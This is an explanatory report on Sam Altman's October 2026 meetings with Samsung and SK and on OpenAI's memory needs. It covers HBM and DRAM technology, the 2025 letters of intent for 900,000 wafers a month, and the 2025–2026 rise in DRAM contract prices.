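# Sam Altman's October 2026 visit to Samsung and OpenAI's search for memory chips

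## Why AI data centers need so much memory, and who makes it

On Saturday 31 October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, south of Seoul, and then had lunch with the leaders of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK hynix makes memory chips. Samsung described the session as one of a series of leadership seminars on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026). *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026) and *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026), however, linked the trip to OpenAI's need for memory. The companies announced no new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

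Memory chips hold the data that a processor is working on. AI data centers use very large quantities of them. Three companies, two of them Korean, make most of the world's supply.

### How DRAM and HBM work

Computers, phones and servers use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which most people call RAM, as their working memory. Each DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis for an investment research site, places DRAM between SRAM and NAND flash in a memory hierarchy. SRAM is built into the processor and responds in less than a nanosecond, but it holds very little. DRAM takes tens of nanoseconds and holds far more. NAND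 flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, takes microseconds but keeps its contents without power.

DRAM comes in several forms. PCs and most servers use DDR5 modules, and phones use a low-power version called LPDDR. Accelerators, the processors that companies such as Nvidia build for AI calculations, mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make HBM, a manufacturer thins finished DRAM chips, stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them, and connects them with tiny vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits next to the accelerator on a shared piece of silicon called an interposer, so data travels only millimetres between them.

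The short distance between HBM and its processor leaves room for many wires. A standard DDR5 module exchanges data with its processor over 64 lines, while a single stack of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, uses 2,048. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a speed for the company's HBM4 of over 11 gigabits per second on each line, which works out to about 2.8 terabytes per second for the stack. A common DDR5 module manages about 0.05 terabytes per second. HBM also saves electricity, since moving data between an accelerator and its memory uses more energy than the calculations do, as Burch points out.

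### What fills the memory when a model runs

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set in training that turn an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, has about 70 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, as much DRAM as a dozen expensive phones contain. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, but their makers don't publish the details.

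The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the accelerator has to fetch all the weights from memory for each token. Nvidia specifies 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for its Rubin accelerator. Reading 140 gigabytes of weights at that speed takes about 6.4 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most about 157 tokens per second. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit would be about 16, even with a faster processor. When the accelerator reads a long prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times per fetch, so the limit is usually how fast it can do the arithmetic.

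Operators get round part of the problem by answering many users at once, since one pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of them. But every conversation brings its own data. For each token that it has read or written, the model stores a "key" and a "value" in every layer, so that it does not have to compute them again. In Llama 3.1 70B this stored context comes to

2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes per token.

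A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, therefore occupies 33 gigabytes. A Rubin accelerator that already holds the weights has 148 gigabytes left, enough for four such conversations. A fifth user must wait, or the operator must move another user's context to slower memory. Reading the contexts also slows the accelerator. With four of them, it reads about 271 gigabytes for each round of tokens, and the maximum speed for each user falls from 157 tokens per second to about 81.

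Engineers can ease these memory demands by storing weights and context in fewer bits and by designing models that use only some of their weights for any one token, although the rest must stay in memory in case the next token needs them. Longer documents, and AI agents that work on a task for hours, increase the demands. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that read "Context is the new bottleneck", as Burch recounts. Training needs even more memory. The usual method stores several extra numbers with each weight, bringing the total to around 16 bytes per weight, so even a 70-billion-weight model takes up more than a terabyte before it processes any text.

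### From one rack to a data center

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack (a cabinet of computing equipment) with 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) that prepare and coordinate the accelerators' work. Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, for a total of 20.7 terabytes per rack.

Each CPU also needs memory. It has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to Counterpoint research figures in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). That adds 54 terabytes per rack, more than two and a half times the amount of HBM. The CPUs use low-power DRAM, similar to the memory in phones, because server modules of this type use a third of the power of DDR modules, according to Micron.

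A data center's electricity supply mainly determines how many racks it can hold. If each rack takes 200 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking (a round number for illustration), a one-gigawatt site can hold 5,000 racks. Those racks contain about 104,000 terabytes of HBM and 270,000 terabytes of low-power DRAM. Combined, that is enough memory for about 31 million high-end phones with 12 gigabytes each.

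CPUs account for a growing part of this memory demand. Counterpoint attributes the change to AI agents, which use CPUs to run programs, search files and call other software between model outputs. According to its figures in 凤凰网, cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for every CPU and now have two, and the ratio is moving towards one to one. AI companies therefore need other memory besides HBM, which gets most of the attention.

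Memory has also become a large part of the cost of AI data centers. In August, the research firm TrendForce estimated that DRAM and NAND together would account for 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). Those shares reflect rising prices as well as growing quantities, so they do not measure how many chips the companies install.

### Why HBM takes supply from PCs and phones

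Memory factories make chips on wafers, thin silicon discs 30 centimetres across, and measure their capacity in wafer starts, the number of discs that enter production each month. OpenAI's first Korean agreements, in October 2025, included a figure of 900,000 wafer starts a month. Burch put Samsung's capacity at about 680,000 wafers a month in February 2026 and SK hynix's at about 620,000. The amount of memory a factory gets from each wafer depends on the type of chip it makes, and HBM yields relatively little.

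Part of the reason is that the vertical wires and the circuits for those 2,048 data lines occupy silicon that would otherwise hold memory cells, so an HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity. Stacking causes further losses, because one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in a twelve-layer stack had a 99% chance of being free of defects, only about 89% of the stacks would work.

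Micron gave the resulting "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 as 3 to 1 in December 2025 and expected it to rise with later generations. In June 2026, S&P Global (2026) summarized remarks by the Micron executive Manish Bhatia and reported that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5. The physical reasons for a ratio well above one are not in doubt, but both figures come from Micron, which gains when customers believe that supply is tight.

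A factory with 100 wafers a month, each good for three units of DDR5 or one unit of HBM, can make 300 units of DDR5. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, it gains 20 units of HBM but loses 60 of DDR5, so its total output falls to 260. The world's memory output, measured in bits, can therefore fall in a year when no factory has closed and every production line is full. By the same ratio, the silicon in one Vera Rubin rack would have supplied about 9,700 phones with 12 gigabytes each, compared with 6,200 based on gigabytes alone.

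AI companies buy ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, so they also compete directly with PC and phone makers for memory. Micron said in December 2025 that it could not meet demand in any of its market segments. Burch reports that in the same month Micron announced it would wind down Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply what it called larger, strategic customers.

The shortage itself limits how much DDR5 production manufacturers will convert to HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster, according to the Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on the company's 30 September earnings call that steep price rises for 2027 had narrowed the gap in profit margin between HBM and conventional DRAM, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会*. When a wafer of DDR5 earns at least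 as much as a wafer of HBM, a manufacturer has little reason to convert it, so HBM buyers have to pay enough to make the switch worthwhile.

### Who makes the memory

Samsung Electronics is the largest producer of DRAM. It also makes phones, which need memory, and runs a foundry, which makes processors that other companies design. SK hynix leads in HBM and belongs to SK Group, a conglomerate with telecom and energy businesses. The third large producer is Micron, of Boise, Idaho.

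Samsung had 39.4% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and SK hynix had 24.9%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The gap narrowed in the third quarter. The table shows TrendForce's third-quarter DRAM shares, from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and HBM shares through the second quarter, from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

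| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | HBM revenue, Q2 2025 | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | 15% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | 64% | 50% |
| Micron | 20.6% | 21% | 18% |

Counterpoint's own DRAM shares for the third quarter, reported by 凤凰网, are almost the same, at 38%, 29% and 21%. Counterpoint gives another 9% to CXMT, a Chinese producer, and expects that share to come under pressure as competitors ship more of the expensive HBM4.

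These are all shares of revenue, which in 2026 reflects prices more than volumes. Counterpoint found that DRAM makers shipped only about 4% more bits in the third quarter, although their revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier. A company can gain share by having more contracts come up for renewal at the right moment. TrendForce attributed SK hynix's third-quarter jump to sharp price increases on products for cloud customers.

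Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean producers, together take two thirds of DRAM revenue and about 83% of HBM revenue. A company that needs large quantities of either has to buy from at least one of them unless Micron can supply everything it wants. Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM in a year, and Counterpoint expects it to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

### Booms, busts and slow building

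High memory prices would normally lead manufacturers to build new factories. They have done so many times before, often with bad results for themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which prices spike, manufacturers invest too much, supply floods the market, prices collapse, and manufacturers cut back until the next shortage.

Memory gluts are hard to avoid. One company's DDR5 memory does much the same job as another's, so buyers go to whoever is cheapest. A factory costs billions of dollars whether it runs or not, so its owner will keep it running as long as the price covers materials and power, even if it never recovers the cost of construction. New capacity also takes years to build. Micron planned to break ground on its first New York factory in early 2026 and expected supply from it in 2030 and beyond. Several companies can respond to the same high price by starting factories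 in the same year, then all bring their chips to market after demand has fallen.

The memory industry had expanded heavily, prices fell below the cost of production, and the financial crisis then cut demand. Qimonda, a German producer that the chipmaker Infineon had spun off in 2006, filed for insolvency in January 2009 after a rescue package from the state of Saxony, Infineon and a Portuguese bank fell through. Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, had grown out of the memory businesses of NEC and Hitachi. It survived the same slump with public money, but low prices and a strong yen led it to file for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, with debts of about 448 billion yen. Micron bought it the following year.

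SK hynix came close to the same end. Its creditors controlled the company, then called Hynix, for much of the 2000s, until SK Telecom became its main shareholder in 2012. In the latest slump, in 2023, SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion.

The surviving producers have good reason to be careful about building, and caution is also profitable. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three large producers will make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. A company that fears the next bust and one that is content with the present shortage would both build slowly, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

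The way memory is sold spreads risk unevenly. Small buyers and traders pay the spot price, the price of chips for immediate sale, which can change daily. Large buyers pay contract prices, which they usually negotiate with manufacturers every quarter. Most published forecasts, such as TrendForce's in heise's *Memory*, are for contract prices. HBM contract prices swing less than those of ordinary DRAM, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, and buyers tend to settle them well ahead. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. But even a yearly contract gives little protection to a manufacturer whose new factory will not open for four years.

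Long-term supply agreements are meant to close that gap. They fix volumes for several years, and some also set price ceilings or require advance payment. TechInsights thinks they may dampen the industry's swings, though none of the current agreements has yet been through a fall in prices. Micron's are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it still wants the chips. By the end of September 2026, Micron had signed 26, with $32 billion in financial commitments from customers, most of it in cash deposits, 鲍 reports. Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said the agreements gave the company a clear enough view of future demand to spend more on new factories.

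## October 2025: OpenAI's first agreements with Samsung and SK hynix

OpenAI's first agreements with the Korean memory makers were much looser than the take-or-pay contracts that Micron later signed with customers. On 1 October 2025, Altman met President Lee Jae-myung, Samsung Electronics executive chairman Jay Y. Lee and SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won at the presidential office in Seoul. The same day, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix on memory for Stargate, its program of large data centers. US President Donald Trump had unveiled Stargate in January as a $500 billion project whose partners included SoftBank and Oracle, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). OpenAI also agreed with the Korean companies and the science ministry to look into building data centers in Korea.

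### What each party signed

Samsung's letter of intent with OpenAI covered four Samsung companies. Samsung (2025) announced that Samsung Electronics would supply DRAM as a "strategic memory partner". It also highlighted its foundry and its chip packaging business, which cuts, stacks and connects finished chips, but reported no order for either.

Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, would work with OpenAI to design, build and run Stargate data centers, in what Samsung called a "potential partnership". SDS had, however, already signed an agreement to resell OpenAI's services in Korea.

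Samsung C&T, a construction company, and Samsung Heavy Industries, a shipbuilder, would develop floating data centers with OpenAI. These need no building land and can use the surrounding water for cooling. Samsung expected them to lower cooling costs and carbon emissions, but acknowledged that technical complexity had so far kept them rare. The two companies also planned to explore floating power plants and control centers. Samsung gave no site, size or date for any of these projects.

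SK hynix signed a letter of intent covering HBM, and SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding, a similar statement of plans, for a data center in southwestern Korea. SK Group (2025) said Chey and Altman had been meeting since 2023 and had discussed AI chips and new ways of combining memory with computing.

Son (2025) reported in *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea* that OpenAI's agreement with the Ministry of Science and ICT was nonbinding. The agreement covered AI in public services, training, support for startups and help for Korean companies that wanted to take part in Stargate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and OpenAI Sign MOU*.

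### Three accounts of 900,000 wafers

OpenAI, Samsung and SK Group all published the figure of 900,000 wafers a month, but described it differently. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a production target, saying that Samsung and SK hynix planned to scale up, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". It used much the same description three weeks later in a policy paper, *AI in South Korea* (2025). Samsung gave the figure as the upper limit of OpenAI's projected demand and said it would "contribute" toward meeting that demand. SK Group also wrote of demand for "up to" 900,000 wafers, but specifically for HBM, and promised a production system that could meet it. SK Group said this was more than double the industry's total HBM capacity.

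OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month makes sense only as production for OpenAI, or as production of certain advanced types of memory. It cannot have meant the two companies' total output, because their combined capacity was already higher. Samsung alone could make 600,000 to 650,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to industry estimates in DIGITIMES, and Burch's figures for early 2026 put the two companies' combined capacity at about 1.3 million.

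The Korean business daily 매일경제 (Maeil Business) put SK hynix's HBM capacity at about 160,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's summary of its report. If OpenAI wanted 900,000 wafers of HBM, it was asking for more than five times that capacity. The newspaper's English article, *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*, described the 900,000 wafers as DRAM that included HBM. That description fits Samsung's announcement better than SK's.

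None of the three companies gave a year for the figure. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy adviser, told reporters that OpenAI was seeking to order the wafers in 2029, according to Reuters. Kim also said that Samsung and SK would in theory need about two new factories to meet the request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 900,000 Wafers Ordered Monthly by OpenAI*. If two factories had to supply all 900,000 wafers a month, each would need capacity equal to about 70% of Samsung's total DRAM capacity at the time, so Kim was probably counting on existing production lines for much of the supply.

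Even so, the investment would be very large. President Lee asked officials to consider relaxing the rules that separate Korea's industrial companies from its financial ones, so that the memory makers could raise money more easily. Kim said South Korea was also open to helping finance Stargate.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

Many later reports said that OpenAI had reserved 40% of the world's DRAM. The calculation appears in Anton Shilov's Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*, which starts with a TechInsights figure of 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month for world capacity in 2024. Analysts expected capacity to grow 8.7% in 2025, to about 2.25 million. Dividing 900,000 by 2.25 million gives 40%.

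매일경제 put world production much lower, at about 1.5 million wafers a month, which would make OpenAI's share 60%. That production estimate looks too low, because if Samsung and SK hynix accounted for about 1.3 million, only 200,000 would remain for Micron, CXMT and every smaller producer.

The 40% figure compares possible demand in 2029 with capacity in 2025. If capacity kept growing by 8.7% a year, it would reach about 3.1 million wafers a month in 2029, and 900,000 wafers would be 29% of that.

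A customer's share of wafers can also differ from its share of memory, because a wafer of HBM holds less memory than a wafer of DDR5. Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI had taken 900,000 wafers of HBM and everyone else had used the other 1.35 million for DDR5. At Micron's ratio of 3 to 1, OpenAI's wafers would have held as much memory as 300,000 wafers of DDR5, or about 18% of the world's total. Other customers would still have lost the use of 40% of the wafers.

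Neither percentage shows that OpenAI bought or reserved anything. The Deep Dive ran the headline *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, but a customer with no right to delivery has not locked up any supply.

### How many accelerators the wafers could equip

The companies did not say how much computing equipment 900,000 wafers a month would support. This report's own estimate, which follows, relies on assumptions about chip size and yield, figures that memory makers seldom publish.

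A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, made up of 96 memory chips of 3 gigabytes each. If each chip measures about 120 square millimetres, roughly 520 fit on a wafer, allowing for waste at its round edge. If two thirds of those end up in working stacks, the wafer supplies about 350 chips, or about one terabyte, which is enough for three or four accelerators. At the 3 to 1 ratio, a wafer of ordinary DRAM supplies about three terabytes.

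A Vera Rubin rack, with 72 accelerators, therefore needs about 20 wafers for its HBM. The 54 terabytes of low-power DRAM attached to its CPUs take another 17 or so.

The power estimate again assumes a round 200 kilowatts per rack, or about 2.8 kilowatts for each accelerator and the equipment around it. Korean plans suggest somewhat less. OpenAI and SK planned 10,000 GPUs for their Korean data center, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI-SK Joint Data Center'... Will Haenam or Jangseong Emerge as the Winner?*, and its initial capacity of 20 megawatts would allow 2 kilowatts for each. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center* gives planned figures of 60,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts for a larger center that SK is building with Amazon in Ulsan, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Those plans may be based on older accelerators that use less power than Rubin.

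| Estimate for 900,000 wafers a month | All HBM, as SK described it | HBM and CPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per rack | 20 | 37 |
| Racks per month | 45,000 | 24,300 |
| Accelerators per month | 3.2 million | 1.75 million |
| Power for one month's racks | 9 gigawatts | 4.9 gigawatts |
| Power for one year's racks | 108 gigawatts | 58 gigawatts |

Even at the smaller total, OpenAI would add 58 gigawatts every year, which is close to South Korea's average electricity consumption. About two months of supply would equip all 10 gigawatts of the original Stargate plan.

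The gap remains under more cautious assumptions. If each wafer supplied only half as much memory and each accelerator used 2 kilowatts, a year's wafers would still equip about 21 gigawatts of data centers. Some of the memory could go into other servers or into replacements for old equipment, and the accelerators of 2029 will probably carry more memory than Rubin. But 900,000 wafers a month is still hard to explain by the data centers OpenAI had announced at the time.

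The 900,000 wafers look closer to the memory needed for what Altman hoped to build eventually. In a September 2025 blog post, he described a vision of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. In October 2025, OpenAI had neither the money nor the power supply to build on that scale.

The figure of 900,000 wafers is probably monthly, though someone may have confused it with a yearly one. A yearly total of 900,000 would equip about 4.9 gigawatts, a much more ordinary size for a project like Stargate. But OpenAI, Samsung and SK all gave the figure per month, and Kim's remark about new factories would make little sense for 900,000 wafers a year, or 75,000 a month. Reuters paraphrased Kim as saying that OpenAI wanted 900,000 wafers "in 2029", without "per month", but it more likely shortened his statement than reported a yearly total.

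### Why the letters bound no one

A supply contract normally states what the seller will deliver, how much, when and at what price. If one side breaks the contract, a court can use those terms to work out the other side's losses. A letter of intent records the parties' plans when they have yet to negotiate the terms.

SK Group said that further discussions would determine "specific supply volumes and arrangements". Neither Korean company announced a price, a delivery schedule or a deposit. If OpenAI had ordered nothing, SK hynix would have had no agreed volume or price on which to base a claim, and neither would OpenAI if SK hynix had sold all its HBM to Nvidia.

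The companies announced these letters of intent without publishing their text. The Deep Dive describes the letters as creating no enforceable obligation to buy or deliver, which is consistent with the companies' announcements. Letters of intent can still contain some binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or exclusive negotiations.

The letters could still influence planning, because memory factories take so long to build that an early forecast from a large customer is useful. But a forecast does not protect the manufacturer if the customer changes its mind. If Samsung or SK hynix built a factory because of its letter, the company itself would bear the risk of another glut.

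Even so, SK hynix shares rose 12% after the agreements, to their highest in more than two decades, and Samsung's rose by as much as 4.7%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025). Hanmi Semiconductor, which supplies SK hynix, gained about 8%.

### The claim about uncut wafers

Tom's Hardware also reported, citing Bloomberg, that Samsung and SK hynix would deliver undiced wafers, which are silicon discs not yet cut into chips. Burch repeated the claim and suggested that this would let OpenAI decide later what kind of memory to make from them.

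That flexibility would be limited because HBM chips need their own circuits and vertical connections, which a manufacturer has to design in before the wafer is finished. OpenAI would also have needed another company to cut, test, stack and package the chips. Shilov noted that nobody had said which company would do this.

The companies' own announcements suggest that the agreements were for finished memory rather than uncut wafers. SK hynix's letter covered the supply of HBM, which consists of assembled stacks. Samsung offered "DRAM solutions" and promoted its packaging skills, which would be of little use to a customer who took the wafers uncut. OpenAI gave its figure in wafer starts, a unit that applies whether the memory ships as wafers or as finished chips. The Free Malaysia Today report also describes agreements to supply chips and does not mention uncut wafers.

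The companies expressed demand in wafers, the industry's usual unit, and some reporters probably misread this to mean that OpenAI would buy whole wafers. Memory makers can sell whole wafers, though, and nobody outside the companies can rule out such a purchase without the text of the letters.

### The data centers planned for Korea

For data centers in Korea, OpenAI announced only agreements to "explore" one with SK Telecom and to "assess" further capacity with the Samsung companies. Kim was more definite at the briefing, saying that OpenAI would set up joint ventures for two centers, each starting at 20 megawatts. Son said Samsung would be the partner in Pohang, on the southeast coast, and SK in South Jeolla province, in the southwest. Kim said the government had persuaded OpenAI to build away from Seoul.

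These projects were small compared with the memory figures. Two 20-megawatt centers could hold about 200 Vera Rubin racks, whose memory would take around 7,400 wafers by the estimate above. That is about six hours of production at 900,000 wafers a month, so nearly all the memory would have gone to data centers elsewhere.

Later in October, Pohang became the final site for a data center that OpenAI was promoting with NeoAI Cloud, which had signed a memorandum with the city in June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City Selected as Site*. In February 2026, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom were preparing to start construction in March. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK* treated this as the first concrete result of the government's cooperation with OpenAI. SK Telecom said the timing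 was still under review, and Samsung SDS declined to comment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026).

In April, SK was still choosing a site for its center. The Asia Business Daily reported that Haenam had cheap land, solar power and plenty of cooling water, while Jangseong was closer to Seoul and next to the city of Gwangju.

By September, OpenAI itself acknowledged that the project was taking longer than expected. Kim Kyung-hoon, who runs its Korean business, said at a press conference that the data center the company needed now differed somewhat from the one it had imagined in October 2025, which was causing the delay, but he did not explain what had changed in the design. Talks were continuing and Kim hoped to have good news soon, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*. The next day, ServerNews'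 *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) described the Korean project as paused and reported that OpenAI had signed up as the main customer of two data centers in Malaysia.

Other data centers in Korea went ahead. Samsung SDS began building one in Gumi, with an initial capacity of 60 megawatts, for Samsung companies and outside customers, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. It is separate from OpenAI's project in Pohang, about 80 kilometres away. As of 10 November 2026, Amazon and SK were building a center in Ulsan and Microsoft was planning one in Busan, while OpenAI was still in talks with Samsung and SK, according to 김 (2026), in *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?*.

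## October 2025 to September 2026: how the memory shortage grew

Contract prices for conventional DRAM (every type except HBM) rose about fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's Korean data centers stayed at the planning stage. Some commentators blame OpenAI's letters of intent, and others orders from the whole cloud industry. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit accuse the three large producers of jointly restricting supply.

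### Contract prices quarter by quarter

Contract prices for most DRAM products had already begun rising in the second quarter of 2025, as PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies bought more, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%*. The three large producers then announced that they would stop making DDR4, the generation of PC and server memory before DDR5, and customers hurried to stock up. In July, TrendForce's *Transition between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) forecast that prices would rise 10–15% in the third quarter.

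TrendForce expected the rise to slow after that. On 24 September, a week before OpenAI signed its letters, it forecast in DRAMeXchange's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) that prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. It raised the forecast to 18–23% on 29 October in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and to 45–50% on 26 November in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). In February 2026, DRAMeXchange reported a final figure of 45–50%.

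DRAM contract prices rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), which predicted a further rise of 58–63% in the second quarter. TrendForce's third-quarter forecast, in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), was a rise of only 13–18%, because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford and long-term agreements covered part of the server memory.

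| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract prices | Price index (Q3 2025 = 100) | Revenue of the DRAM industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +10–15% (forecast) | 100 | $41.4 billion |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 148 | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | 288 | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | 463 | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (forecast) | 535 | $192.6 billion |

The index uses the middle of each range. It would end at about 500 with the lowest figures throughout and about 571 with the highest. Revenue gives a rough check on the forecasts. In the second quarter, revenue rose 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq, so the price forecast for that quarter looks about right. Revenue rose another 24.5% in the third quarter. A 13–18% price increase and modest growth in shipments would not readily explain a rise that large, so prices may have gone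 up more than TrendForce expected, although the revenue totals also include HBM.

Some customers did not pay the full increase immediately. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's average price rose by about 40%, SK hynix's by around 25% and Micron's by about 17%. DRAMeXchange attributed the differences to Micron's earlier contract negotiations and to SK hynix's larger share of HBM, whose prices move less.

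In the summer of 2025, US shops charged around $100 for a 32 GB kit of DDR5 (two memory modules for a desktop PC). If the kit's price had followed the contract index exactly, it would have cost about $290 in early 2026 and $535 in the third quarter.

Shop prices were less steady than contract prices. Burch reports that 32 GB kits more than doubled in price between July and December 2025, well ahead of contract prices. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* reports that by April 2026 weak demand had made DDR5 slightly cheaper, while contract prices kept climbing. razomua.media's *Three DRAM Makers Control 90% of Market* describes a desktop kit of unspecified size that cost $80–100 in 2024 and $599 on Amazon in mid-2026. This is only one listing from a minor outlet, but the price is close to the estimate.

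### How supply moved to data centers

Producers had begun to favor data centers before the price surge. Ending DDR4 production freed lines for newer server memory and HBM. In November 2025, Samsung said it would convert some of its Korean NAND flash production to DRAM, although NAND was also scarce. According to Burch, Samsung stopped quoting DDR5 prices the same month because it could not promise deliveries beyond its existing contracts.

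On 3 December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory modules and solid-state drives to consumers for nearly 30 years. Micron said AI data centers had caused a surge in demand. It planned to keep shipping Crucial products until February 2026.

Micron closed Crucial without shutting any factory, and it could sell the chips to other customers. People who build their own PCs could still buy modules from brands such as Corsair and Kingston, but those brands need chips from the same few producers and now had to compete with data centers for them. Micron also continued to supply makers of PCs and phones, so The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* exaggerated in reporting that Micron had redirected all its wafers to enterprise and data center customers.

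In 2026, ordinary server memory put the most pressure on prices. As cloud companies broadened their spending from training AI models to running them, they bought general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, according to DRAMeXchange. General-purpose servers use RDIMMs, modules built from much the same DDR5 chips as desktop memory kits. HBM contract prices, however, fell that year, which slowed the rise in SK hynix's average prices.

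Memory producers' stocks fell from nine and a half weeks of supply in July 2025 to only three weeks in early December, according to Burch. Little new factory space was ready in 2026, so producers increased output mainly by using finer manufacturing processes, which fit more memory on each wafer. They sent most of the additional output to servers.

Price increases for server memory soon spread to other kinds of memory. Producers had too few chips to fill every order, so they could favor customers willing to pay more. Cloud companies accepted large increases because a missing memory module can hold up a server that costs far more. PC and phone makers then had to offer similar increases or lose part of their allocation. TrendForce described this pattern in its reviews of the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

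### What happened to PCs, phones and consoles

Higher memory prices reached consumers with a delay, because manufacturers first used up parts they had bought more cheaply. In July 2026, TrendForce expected retail prices to rise for all notebooks and reduce full-year shipments. It also expected phone makers to raise prices in the third quarter and sell fewer phones as a result. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) names memory as the main cause of recent price increases for game consoles and PCs. In December 2025, a 64 GB DDR5 kit already cost more than a game console, according to Burch.

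Some manufacturers could not pass on the cost. *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, 2026) described companies that were already in price wars when their memory bills went up.

In the first half of 2026, phone makers accepted almost any price that memory producers quoted. By the third quarter, they were resisting higher prices as their own sales weakened. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* projected an increase of 8–13% for phone memory, less than for DRAM as a whole.

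Weaker consumer demand in 2026 mostly slowed the rise in memory prices instead of lowering them, as it normally would, because producers were moving capacity from phone and PC memory to server memory at the same time. When a phone maker cancelled an order, a cloud company could use the chips or production capacity this freed.

Smaller producers of older memory did very well. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that makes DDR3 and DDR4, increased its quarterly revenue from $627 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.55 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its operating margin rose from 6% to 39.1% in the last quarter of 2025.

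### Did OpenAI's letters set off the shortage?

The letters of intent did not remove any chips from the market in 2025, because they did not oblige OpenAI to buy any and the 900,000 wafers a month were apparently meant for 2029. If the letters caused a shortage, it was by changing what other buyers expected.

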